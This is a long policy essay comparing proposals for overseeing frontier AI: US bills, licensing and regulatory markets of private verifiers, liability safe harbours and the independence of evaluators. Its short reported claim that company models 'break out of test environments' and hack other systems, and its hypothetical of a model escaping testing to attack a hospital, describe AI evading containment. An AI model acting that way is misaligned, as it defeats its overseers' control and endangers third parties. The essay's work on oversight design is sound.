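Members of Congress have gone further than either company. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December there were three serious proposals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models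 and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, and Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July. The July version covered any developer that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and added duties for those that spent the most on AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). This replaced the revenue test in the earlier draft. The newsletter Policy Gradients noted that the July bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan has since dropped that provision in a revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding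 federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Microsoft had already proposed a licensing body for powerful models in 2023.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, and it is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable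 for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

| | Who decides | Who tests | What happens to a release by default | When powers begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, unless the agency or a court acts on one of four violations | The developer and an independent evaluator | It goes ahead | Independent evaluation within six months of enactment; no date for the power to block |
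| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI, with periodic assessments by private bodies it certifies | It goes ahead after the evaluation, or when CAISI's deadline passes | Once CAISI has the capacity |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | Independent verification organisations (private testing bodies) | It goes ahead unless the government blocks it | No date in Hashim and colleagues' account |
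| MONITOR Act | The government, which must approve each release | Independent verification organisations | The model stays off the market until approval | No date in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The commerce secretary, who can block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies | It goes ahead if the model meets federal standards and the secretary does not block it | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

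The defaults would matter most when the agency is slow, underfunded or unsure. If the agency never acted on Heron, the MONITOR Act would keep it off the market, while the revised FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint would allow its release.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials would dispute this, since the White House insisted in July that OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6. A developer can challenge the refusal of a licence in court much more easily than an informal request from the White House, so in that respect a licensing law might give developers more protection than they have now.

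In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. All three congressional proposals will also be hard to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need either the signature of a president who has shown little interest in an AI regulator or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

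### Accepting a risk for other people

Supporters of an agency usually make three claims. Releasing a dangerous model puts people at risk who never agreed to it, and only a public body has a mandate to accept that risk for them. Some developers will refuse to cooperate, and only law can bind them. Finally, stopping a release against the developer's wishes requires coercive power, which belongs to the state.

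The claim about a mandate is a strong objection to self-regulation. Suppose a criminal uses Heron to shut down a hospital. The patients did not buy Heron, have no contract with Larkspur and get no share of its profits. Larkspur can take risks with its shareholders' money, and independent experts can estimate how likely an attack is, but neither has the authority to decide for the patients that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack is acceptable.

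Elected officials regularly decide whether to accept the risks of things they could not build, such as dams and vaccines, with specialists advising them. Critics who say that officials do not understand AI models well enough to decide on a release are right that skilled staff are scarce, but they confuse estimating a risk with deciding whether to accept it.

The government also has expertise that developers lack. Whether Heron's sister model would help someone build a biological weapon depends partly on classified knowledge, which most of Larkspur's engineers may not see. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline, would have the Energy Department's laboratories work with the defence, intelligence and health agencies to publish AI hazard levels within six months. These would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety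 levels for work with dangerous germs. The outline also compares examiners inside AI companies to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories and watch production. The SAFE AI Act would similarly place evaluators where they could learn from the developers' engineers, although the government would still have to find qualified evaluators.

Congress could write the acceptable level of risk into law and let a supervised private body decide whether Heron meets it, so a mandate to set that level does not by itself justify having an official judge each model. This arrangement would work reasonably well for familiar dangers but badly for an ability nobody foresaw, because whoever judges the model would then also decide how much risk the public will bear. The case for leaving that judgement to an official is therefore strongest for models that can do something new.

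### Binding companies that refuse

Developers sometimes show restraint when no law requires it. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, gives examples in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month that spring with unreleased models at four labs. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its technology since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis argues that AI regulation tends to copy what companies already do.

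These examples are good evidence that some companies can restrain themselves, but much weaker evidence of what a company will do when restraint would hurt its business and a competitor is about to launch. Meta has said that it does not want government review before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, but it argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". Meta accepts some oversight, since it signed the September accord, but a voluntary scheme cannot include a check that one of the largest developers rejects.

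Meta's argument is also the main objection about speed. Review need not take long, at least while there are few frontier models. Even with CAISI's tests, GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview began. But a small agency could easily fall behind if several developers submitted models in the same week.

Drug regulation gives some idea of how money and deadlines can affect a regulator. In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took two years or more to review a new drug. Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for committing to target dates, and review times roughly halved within a decade. The deadlines may have reduced safety. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs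 approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed some of their data.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a model could be released if CAISI missed its deadline, whereas a drug cannot go on the market just because the FDA missed one. A Congress or president who wanted weak oversight could therefore get it by understaffing CAISI. A better rule might be to give the agency one short extension and require it to explain publicly why it needs the time.

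Writing the law takes longer than reviewing a model. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks between the publication of the draft Great American AI Act and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, which is very fast for Congress. More than four months later, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait for most of the SAFE AI Act's measures its biggest problem. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Executive pressure can move faster than legislation, but a developer that ignored the SI Force's deadline would face no statutory penalty.

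The claim that only law can bind unwilling companies is mostly right, but a government can also get compliance without a law if its threats are serious enough. That is roughly what happened to OpenAI in June, and few supporters of an agency would want to rely on threats.

### Stopping a release

If Larkspur is determined to sell Heron and has its own data centres, someone needs legal power to stop the release. Some private pressure can stop a product. Cloud companies could refuse to run Heron, insurers could refuse to cover Larkspur, and an industry body could expel the company. But a cloud company may be Larkspur's investor or competitor, and expulsion only closes a business if the law makes membership compulsory.

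Anthropic's phrase "block or deter" also allows for deterrence. Larkspur might hold Heron back without an order if it expected ruinous fines or lawsuits. Deterrence works best when the harm is likely to be traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. A company facing claims for a pandemic would go bankrupt, and once claims exceed what it can pay, a larger disaster would cost it nothing extra. This is a good reason to have a power to block releases in addition to liability.

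The agency also has to be able to act in time. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no later order will get them back. Some of the harm may come before any release. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models already "break out of test environments" and hack other companies' systems. An agency that could only block public releases would act too late in such cases. The SAFE AI Act covers use inside the company, unlike OpenAI's compulsory pre-release evaluation.

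However, a court could hold the coercive power instead of the agency that evaluates the model. In one version of Anthropic's plan, the agency would sue and a judge would issue the order. This would be slower, but for imminent dangers Anthropic suggests temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

### A White House in control of the agency

On 14 September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Gadinis takes this as a warning about every plan for an AI agency. He argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could fire the head of any such agency.

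A president who controlled the agency could have it approve a friendly company's model in a week and spend months finding problems with a rival's. The agency could also make approval depend on something unrelated to safety, such as how a model answers questions about the president. Or it could let every model through while assuring the public that the government had checked them.

Secrecy would make all of this hard to detect. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on a lawsuit over how little the agencies had revealed about their testing of frontier models. Critics alleged that the administration could be using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. The allegation may be wrong, but outsiders can't check whether the agencies hold all developers to the same standard while that standard is secret.

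Gadinis would rather have an independent board write safety standards and a corps of auditors check that developers follow them. His model is accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up an international committee to write standards, and for 25 years it was something of a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, and the United States uses a similar board of its own.

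This design would make it much harder for a president to rewrite the safety standards, and it deserves more attention than Congress has given it. But Gadinis goes too far when he writes that accounting "solved this exact problem fifty years ago". The United States already had an independent standards board and private auditors when Enron collapsed, and Congress still thought it necessary to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Accounting standards bind American companies because the SEC enforces them, and the president can now fire the SEC's commissioners. An AI standards board would need a similar enforcer, which would give the White House influence again.

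Auditors would also struggle with dangers that the standard did not anticipate. If the standard covered attacks on hospital networks but not on water systems, and Heron turned out to be good at attacking water systems, Larkspur could pass its audit and release a dangerous model. Someone would need the authority to block the release even though the model had passed.

Supporters of an agency can also reply to Gadinis that the White House already has this power, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. Refusing to create an agency would leave such powers in place. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons. It could also require officials to hold equally capable models to the same standard and to defend their decisions quickly in court, as Anthropic suggests. State laws would offer some protection against a president who wanted the agency to do nothing,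 if Congress left them in force, as all three December proposals would.

These protections have drawbacks. A rule that prevents officials from acting on their own assessment of a risk would make it harder for a president to punish a company he dislikes, but it would also stop an honest official from acting when she thinks Heron's evaluator has missed something. Requiring approval before every release protects the public from an idle agency, but it gives the most leverage to a hostile agency, which can hurt a developer just by delaying.

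A reasonable compromise would allow a model's release after a fixed review period unless the agency blocked it and gave written reasons. The agency could act on its own evidence, provided a judge reviewed the block within days. This would not protect the public if the agency never blocked anything, but publishing the test results would at least let states, courts and voters see what it had allowed.

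## Competing private bodies approved by government

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed letting AI developers choose their regulator and switch to another, which they cannot do under an SRO or a public agency. Government would decide what results regulation must achieve, then license several private regulators, some of them for-profit companies. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them.

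In theory the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains that every regulator would have to show that it achieved the outcomes government had set, or risk losing its licence. For self-driving cars, government might set a maximum number of crashes per million miles. One regulator might then inspect the software, while another might track the cars on the road.

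### Ball's framework

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) adapted the idea with two large changes. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws of this kind.

A legislature would first create a commission to license the private bodies. In a federal version, some seats would go to officials such as the head of the government's standards institute, and the president and Congress would fill the others, preferably with people from outside government. The commission would check that applicants were competent and independent of the industry. It could investigate the licensed bodies and would periodically decide whether to renew their licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

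Suppose Larkspur, the developer of the imaginary model Heron, picks a licensed body called Calder. Calder publishes safety and security standards, certifies that Larkspur meets them, and audits the company once a year. The certificate covers the whole company, not just Heron, because Ball thinks developers update their models too often for "the model" to be a useful thing to regulate.

Larkspur then has a safe harbour, which means nobody can sue it in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if Calder withdraws the certificate. The protection does not cover claims under consumer and civil rights statutes, or harm from the company's own use of a model. Patients could sue Larkspur if Heron escaped from its test environment and shut down a hospital,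 but not if a customer used Heron to do the same thing.

The commission can revoke Calder's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. Every company Calder has certified, including the careful ones, would immediately lose its protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and he wants it to deter developers from choosing a body known for leniency.

### From California to Congress

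California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, was originally close to this design. Its early version tied certification to a legal presumption that could protect developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Fathom was looking for legislators in other states to introduce similar bills.

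The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and procedures for ending their designation. An IVO may charge developers market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, but no developer has to hire one. The signed version drops the safe harbour, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

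Dropping the safe harbour was probably good for injured Californians, but it removed developers' main reason to volunteer for certification. The remaining incentives are a certificate to show customers and insurers, and some help in court.

Other states have moved cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of an IVO framework and a possible licensing scheme, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Illinois went further in one respect by making an audit compulsory, but Bramwell (2026) objected in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist".

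Proposals in Congress would make the idea compulsory. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI's director license and oversee IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July text of its successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gave that job to a new under secretary of commerce. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO. The IVO would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

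The July text also set an odd standard for IVOs to apply. A developer's precautions would be adequate if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of at least $1 billion in damage. The under secretary would approve each IVO's methods in advance, but a private body chosen by Larkspur would apply them, and so would weigh Heron's usefulness against other people's lives. The case for having an official decide is strongest for that judgement.

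Hashim and colleagues note that two of the three December proposals rely on IVOs. Congress has passed neither, so the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors will arrive before any federal licence exists to show which auditors are qualified.

### When competition lowers standards

Suppose Calder has a rival, Thornbury, and Larkspur wants a certificate before it sells Heron. Calder gives untrained volunteers 40 hours to break into a copy of a hospital network. Some succeed, and Calder asks for a repair that will take two months. Thornbury offers a four-hour trial, in which nobody gets in. If the government discovers how easy that trial was to pass, it will revoke Thornbury's licence and Larkspur will lose its certificate. The amounts below are invented.

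| | Thornbury | Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the easy trial | $10 million in profit from winning the client | $100 million from avoiding the delay |
| Loss if the government revokes the licence | $50 million | $400 million |
| Expected loss with a 2% chance of revocation | $1 million | $8 million |
| Expected loss with a 40% chance of revocation | $20 million | $160 million |

If officials only read paperwork, they might catch one in fifty easy trials. Both companies then profit from the easy trial, and Calder has to shorten its own trial or lose its clients. Competition has lowered the standard, even though both bodies are licensed and nobody took a bribe.

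If officials repeat many of the trials themselves, the chance of revocation might rise to 40%. Thornbury would then expect to lose twice what it gains, and Larkspur would not want the easy trial even if it were free. With these numbers, Thornbury changes its mind once the chance passes 20%. The two bodies then have to compete in some other way, such as by finding out how to run the full trial in a week, which is the kind of competition Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

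That chance depends on the government's willingness to act as well as on its ability to detect a bad trial. If every leading developer had moved to Thornbury, revoking its licence would leave them all without certificates at once. If a commission caught 40% of easy trials but revoked a licence only one time in ten, the risk would fall to 4%, and easy trials would be profitable again. Ball's penalty is therefore least believable when most developers use a lax body, which is also when it is most needed. Accounting has had this problem. The criminal case against Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed the firm in 2002 and left four large ones. When KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled, by most accounts partly because they feared losing another. A commission would do better with some smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients, and a grace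 period in which careful developers could move to another body.

The July FRONTIER Act had some strong checks on paper. The under secretary could order a fresh assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The government would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if its clients' models turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Thornbury's own staff would be another source of information, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

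The main formal model of a regulatory market for AI, *Both eyes open* (2023), reaches a similar result using evolutionary game theory, in which regulators and AI companies gradually adopt whatever behaviour earns them the most. It assumes a government strong enough to make every company choose a regulator. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly. When regulators are watchful, companies behave safely, so regulators earn few bounties and stop investing in better tests. The model instead supports "vigilant incentives", under which government pays regulators by default and withholds the money if it finds that they missed something they should have caught. This still requires someone in government to find what regulators missed. The model is also only theoretical, and no government has yet tried a regulatory market on frontier AI.

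Credit rating has the weakness described in the pessimistic half of the example. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so a strict agency risks losing clients to a more lenient one.

Shipping is a more encouraging example. Shipowners choose among private classification societies, which certify that ships are sound. European and Canadian port authorities also inspect the ships, and they publish how often each society's failings lead them to detain a ship, so a lenient society gets a bad public score.

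Port inspectors can do this because they examine thousands of ships a year. AI catastrophes will hopefully be much rarer. If a careless IVO's clients have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful IVO's clients have a 0.5% chance, the careless IVO will still have a clean record after five years about 90% of the time, against 98% for the careful one. A government that waited for outcomes would learn almost nothing. It would have to judge the IVOs by their tests and by near misses, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want. Hadfield and Clark wanted officials to set outcomes and leave the methods to private regulators, but for the worst risks, officials would need to understand those methods very well.

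Fathom itself now accepts part of this. It wants oversight of catastrophic risks to be compulsory, and it concedes that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary oversight. But in July it praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing what it called "competing verification organizations".

### Several bodies or one regulator

Ball still has good reasons to distrust a single central regulator. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he expects overseers to need AI to write tests and monitor developers automatically. Several bodies could try different methods, and some could specialise in robotics or in models whose weights anyone can download. Competition would also limit the tendency of rules to become longer and more expensive. He also worries about lobbying by the professions that AI threatens. His best evidence is that the bureau that enforces American export controls on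 AI chips has support from both parties, yet Congress has not given it the funds or computer systems to do the job.

Private bodies could raise plenty of money, but the commission that licenses them would still depend on Congress for its funding. If Congress underfunded it, officials would read paperwork instead of repeating trials, and the result would be the same as in the first half of the Thornbury example. An underfunded agency that tests models itself is also bad, but developers cannot choose a more lenient one.

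IVOs would also have very few frontier AI developers as customers. If five developers divide their business among three IVOs, at least one IVO will have no more than one client, and an IVO with a single client will find it hard to fail that client's model. Ball's specialist niches might give an IVO other income, but a body that certifies warehouse robots may be poor at judging whether Heron can attack a hospital. Congress seems to have noticed the problem, since the July FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report on how many IVOs existed and whether they were independent.

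The strongest part of Ball's case is experimentation, which does not require letting developers choose who tests their models. A public agency could hire several testing bodies and assign them to models itself. To win more work, these bodies would have to impress the government instead of developers.

### People harmed by a certified model

Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI to older technologies. He argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and that intelligence can be misused in even more ways than a telephone. He also argues that plaintiffs sue the richest defendant, whoever is to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would sue Anthropic. In his view, judges and juries without technical knowledge would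 then set safety standards for the whole industry based on unusual individual cases.

The telephone comparison is weak. A telephone company doesn't decide what callers may say, but Larkspur trains Heron to refuse certain requests and can watch for customers who get around the refusals. Ball himself lists both kinds of safeguard among the tasks that only a developer could take primary responsibility for. He would reply that certification enforces them better than a jury could, which is plausible if Calder does its job. If Thornbury certified Larkspur, the public would have poor oversight and no right to sue.

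The hospital's patients would bear their own losses, because the criminal who used Heron probably has no money and Larkspur would be immune unless the patients could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Nobody asked the patients before limiting their claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

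Ball offers some softer versions. The protection could stop at a certain level of damage, such as $500 million. But large developers could pay most claims below that level, which is where lawsuits deter them best, so this version would keep the immunity where it does the most harm. He also suggests a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. This would be much fairer, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and the presumption would mainly make the certificate strong evidence for the developer.

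The federal programme for vaccine injuries, which Ball cites in his criticism of the courts, is a better model. He points out that an estimated 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with only about half the money from tort awards. The programme protects manufacturers from most lawsuits, and Ball's framework offers similar protection. But his framework lacks the programme's fund, which is financed by a small tax on each dose and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault.

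The verification section of the July FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the IVO rather than the developer that hires it. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This would help attract IVOs to a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But sometimes the overseer is the only party left to sue. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and went bankrupt in 2010 after the fraud came out. PIP's quality controls had been certified by the German firm TÜV Rheinland, one of many private bodies that European governments had approved and manufacturers could choose among. Thousands of women sued TÜV, and in 2021 a French appeals court found it negligent, which would not be enough to hold an IVO liable under the FRONTIER Act.

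## Independent expertise

TÜV Rheinland did not own PIP or share in its profits. But PIP chose TÜV and paid its fees, and it could have looked for another certifier if TÜV had become difficult. TÜV was independent of PIP in some ways and dependent on it in others. The same is true of almost everyone who now checks frontier AI, so it helps to separate five kinds of independence. For an expert who judges Larkspur, they are:

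- Money. Larkspur does not pay the expert, fund the expert's employer or give either of them shares.
- Appointment. Larkspur does not choose the expert and cannot veto or remove one.
- Access. The expert can see the necessary evidence without needing Larkspur's permission.
- Publication. The expert can publish the findings, including those that Larkspur dislikes.
- Career prospects. The expert is not hoping for a job, a contract or an invitation back that depends on pleasing Larkspur.

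An expert can depend on a government, a donor or a rival developer in the same five ways.

### Independent in one way and not in another

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic relied on. Anthropic chose which private material to share with METR, so METR had little independent access, but it could still publish an unfavorable conclusion.

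METR's staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. Publication was harder this time because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman pointed out from METR's disclosures that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment.

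None of this shows that METR got the answer wrong. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic's report had not accepted. METR would probably have left out this disagreement if it had been trying to please Anthropic.

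Evaluators funded by charities may still have financial ties to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, the billionaires who invest in them, the foundations those billionaires fund, and the evaluators those foundations support. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspect oil companies. His argument is about structure and appearances, and he does not identify a finding that a donor changed. It is still a fair challenge to evaluators who treat charitable funding as enough to establish their independence. Developers also fund research on oversight directly. Google, for example, supported *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study of how outsiders should get access to models.

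Staff also move from developers to independent organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's former policy chief founded a non-profit that calls for independent safety audits. Past employment is probably less worrying than a pending job offer, at least once the person has sold any shares, because Larkspur can withdraw an offer but cannot take back a salary it paid three years ago. A former engineer may also know where to find the company's awkward test results.

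### Panels that assess evidence

Some experts serve on assessment panels, which review existing studies, debate what they show, and summarize them for governments. Others are evaluators, who test models directly or audit a developer's safety practices. A panel can do useful work from published research, so the main worry is who appoints its members and who can alter its report. Evaluators depend much more on access to developers' models and practices.

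The best-known assessment panel is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which helps with regional balance.

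The panel produces a yearly report, the first in 2026, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The report could say that models like Heron have made attacks on hospitals easier, but not tell a government to ban Heron. Members have to disclose financial and professional interests, but the rules do not exclude people who work for technology companies. The panel also has no power to make Larkspur show it anything, so it may never learn of Larkspur's most worrying results if they are unpublished.

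States have a lot of influence over appointments to such panels, and companies can lobby them. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The next year the US government backed another candidate, who won. Nobody has proved that the memo caused this, but ExxonMobil was able to seek Watson's removal without paying him or editing his work.

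Governments may disregard a report from a panel that ignores them. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy while the UN was still negotiating the panel's design. They proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government write the annual report. A council of 40 states would approve the list of experts and the final text. Four working groups would do more detailed studies, and each could include up to three people with industry ties. A council of companies could comment on drafts.

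The voting rules protect the experts much better than the IPCC's procedure does. Suppose the experts write that models like Heron have made hospitals less safe, and the government of Larkspur's home country objects. That government could add a dissenting footnote by itself, but to change the sentence it would need two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence.

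However, the council would need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report. Fourteen states voting together could therefore block approval, and experts who expected this might soften the draft. The ban on industry ties covers only current employees and people who earn significant money as consultants. Morse and colleagues would let former employees serve, probably because the committee would be hard to fill without them.

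Under the UN's simpler arrangement, states vote on the panel's members but not on the wording of its report. This leaves the panel freer to publish than it would have been under the Oxford plan. But the panel may have less influence where it matters most, because the United States, home to most leading developers, voted against the appointments.

The European Union's scientific panel has fewer political duties. The European Commission selects its members, up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel's one real power under the EU's AI Act is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk.

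An alert about Heron would let the panel start a case without Larkspur's agreement. The AI Office could then demand documents, test Heron or appoint outside experts to test it, and eventually require Larkspur to restrict or withdraw the model. It could also do nothing, because the alert is only advice. The Commission chooses the panel's members and decides whether to act on their alerts, so the panel is more independent of developers than of the Commission. Even so, the AI Office would find it awkward to ignore a written alert from its own scientists, especially if Heron later caused harm.

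### Conditions for evaluators

Evaluators have begun writing rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators complete a checklist and publish it with their findings. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum.

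AEF-1 requires that the developer exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. This improves on a bare assurance of independence because readers can compare the answers with what they know.

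*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies some large gaps in the standard. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic counted as a "No", as would someone who left Larkspur last month. Many scientific journals ask about earlier ties, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

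AEF-1 also does not bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shares. Anthropic, for example, invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. The announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had itself considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down. American heart associations handle such conflicts sensibly by letting a panellist with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

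In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said they wanted evaluators to work inside their offices. The Forum replied on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer, and no payment that depends on the result. Developers should not own or govern them.
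- Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers could redact only to protect critical interests, such as security and trade secrets, and only within a time limit.
- Developers should not be able to punish an evaluator for an unflattering result, whether by suing or by cutting off funds.
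- Evaluators should have the same access as a senior employee doing a comparable risk assessment, including private conversations with staff.

The conditions are sound, even though several signatories run organisations that would get work from this plan. They cover most of the five kinds of independence, but the letter lets the developer choose its evaluators and gives little detail on job offers.

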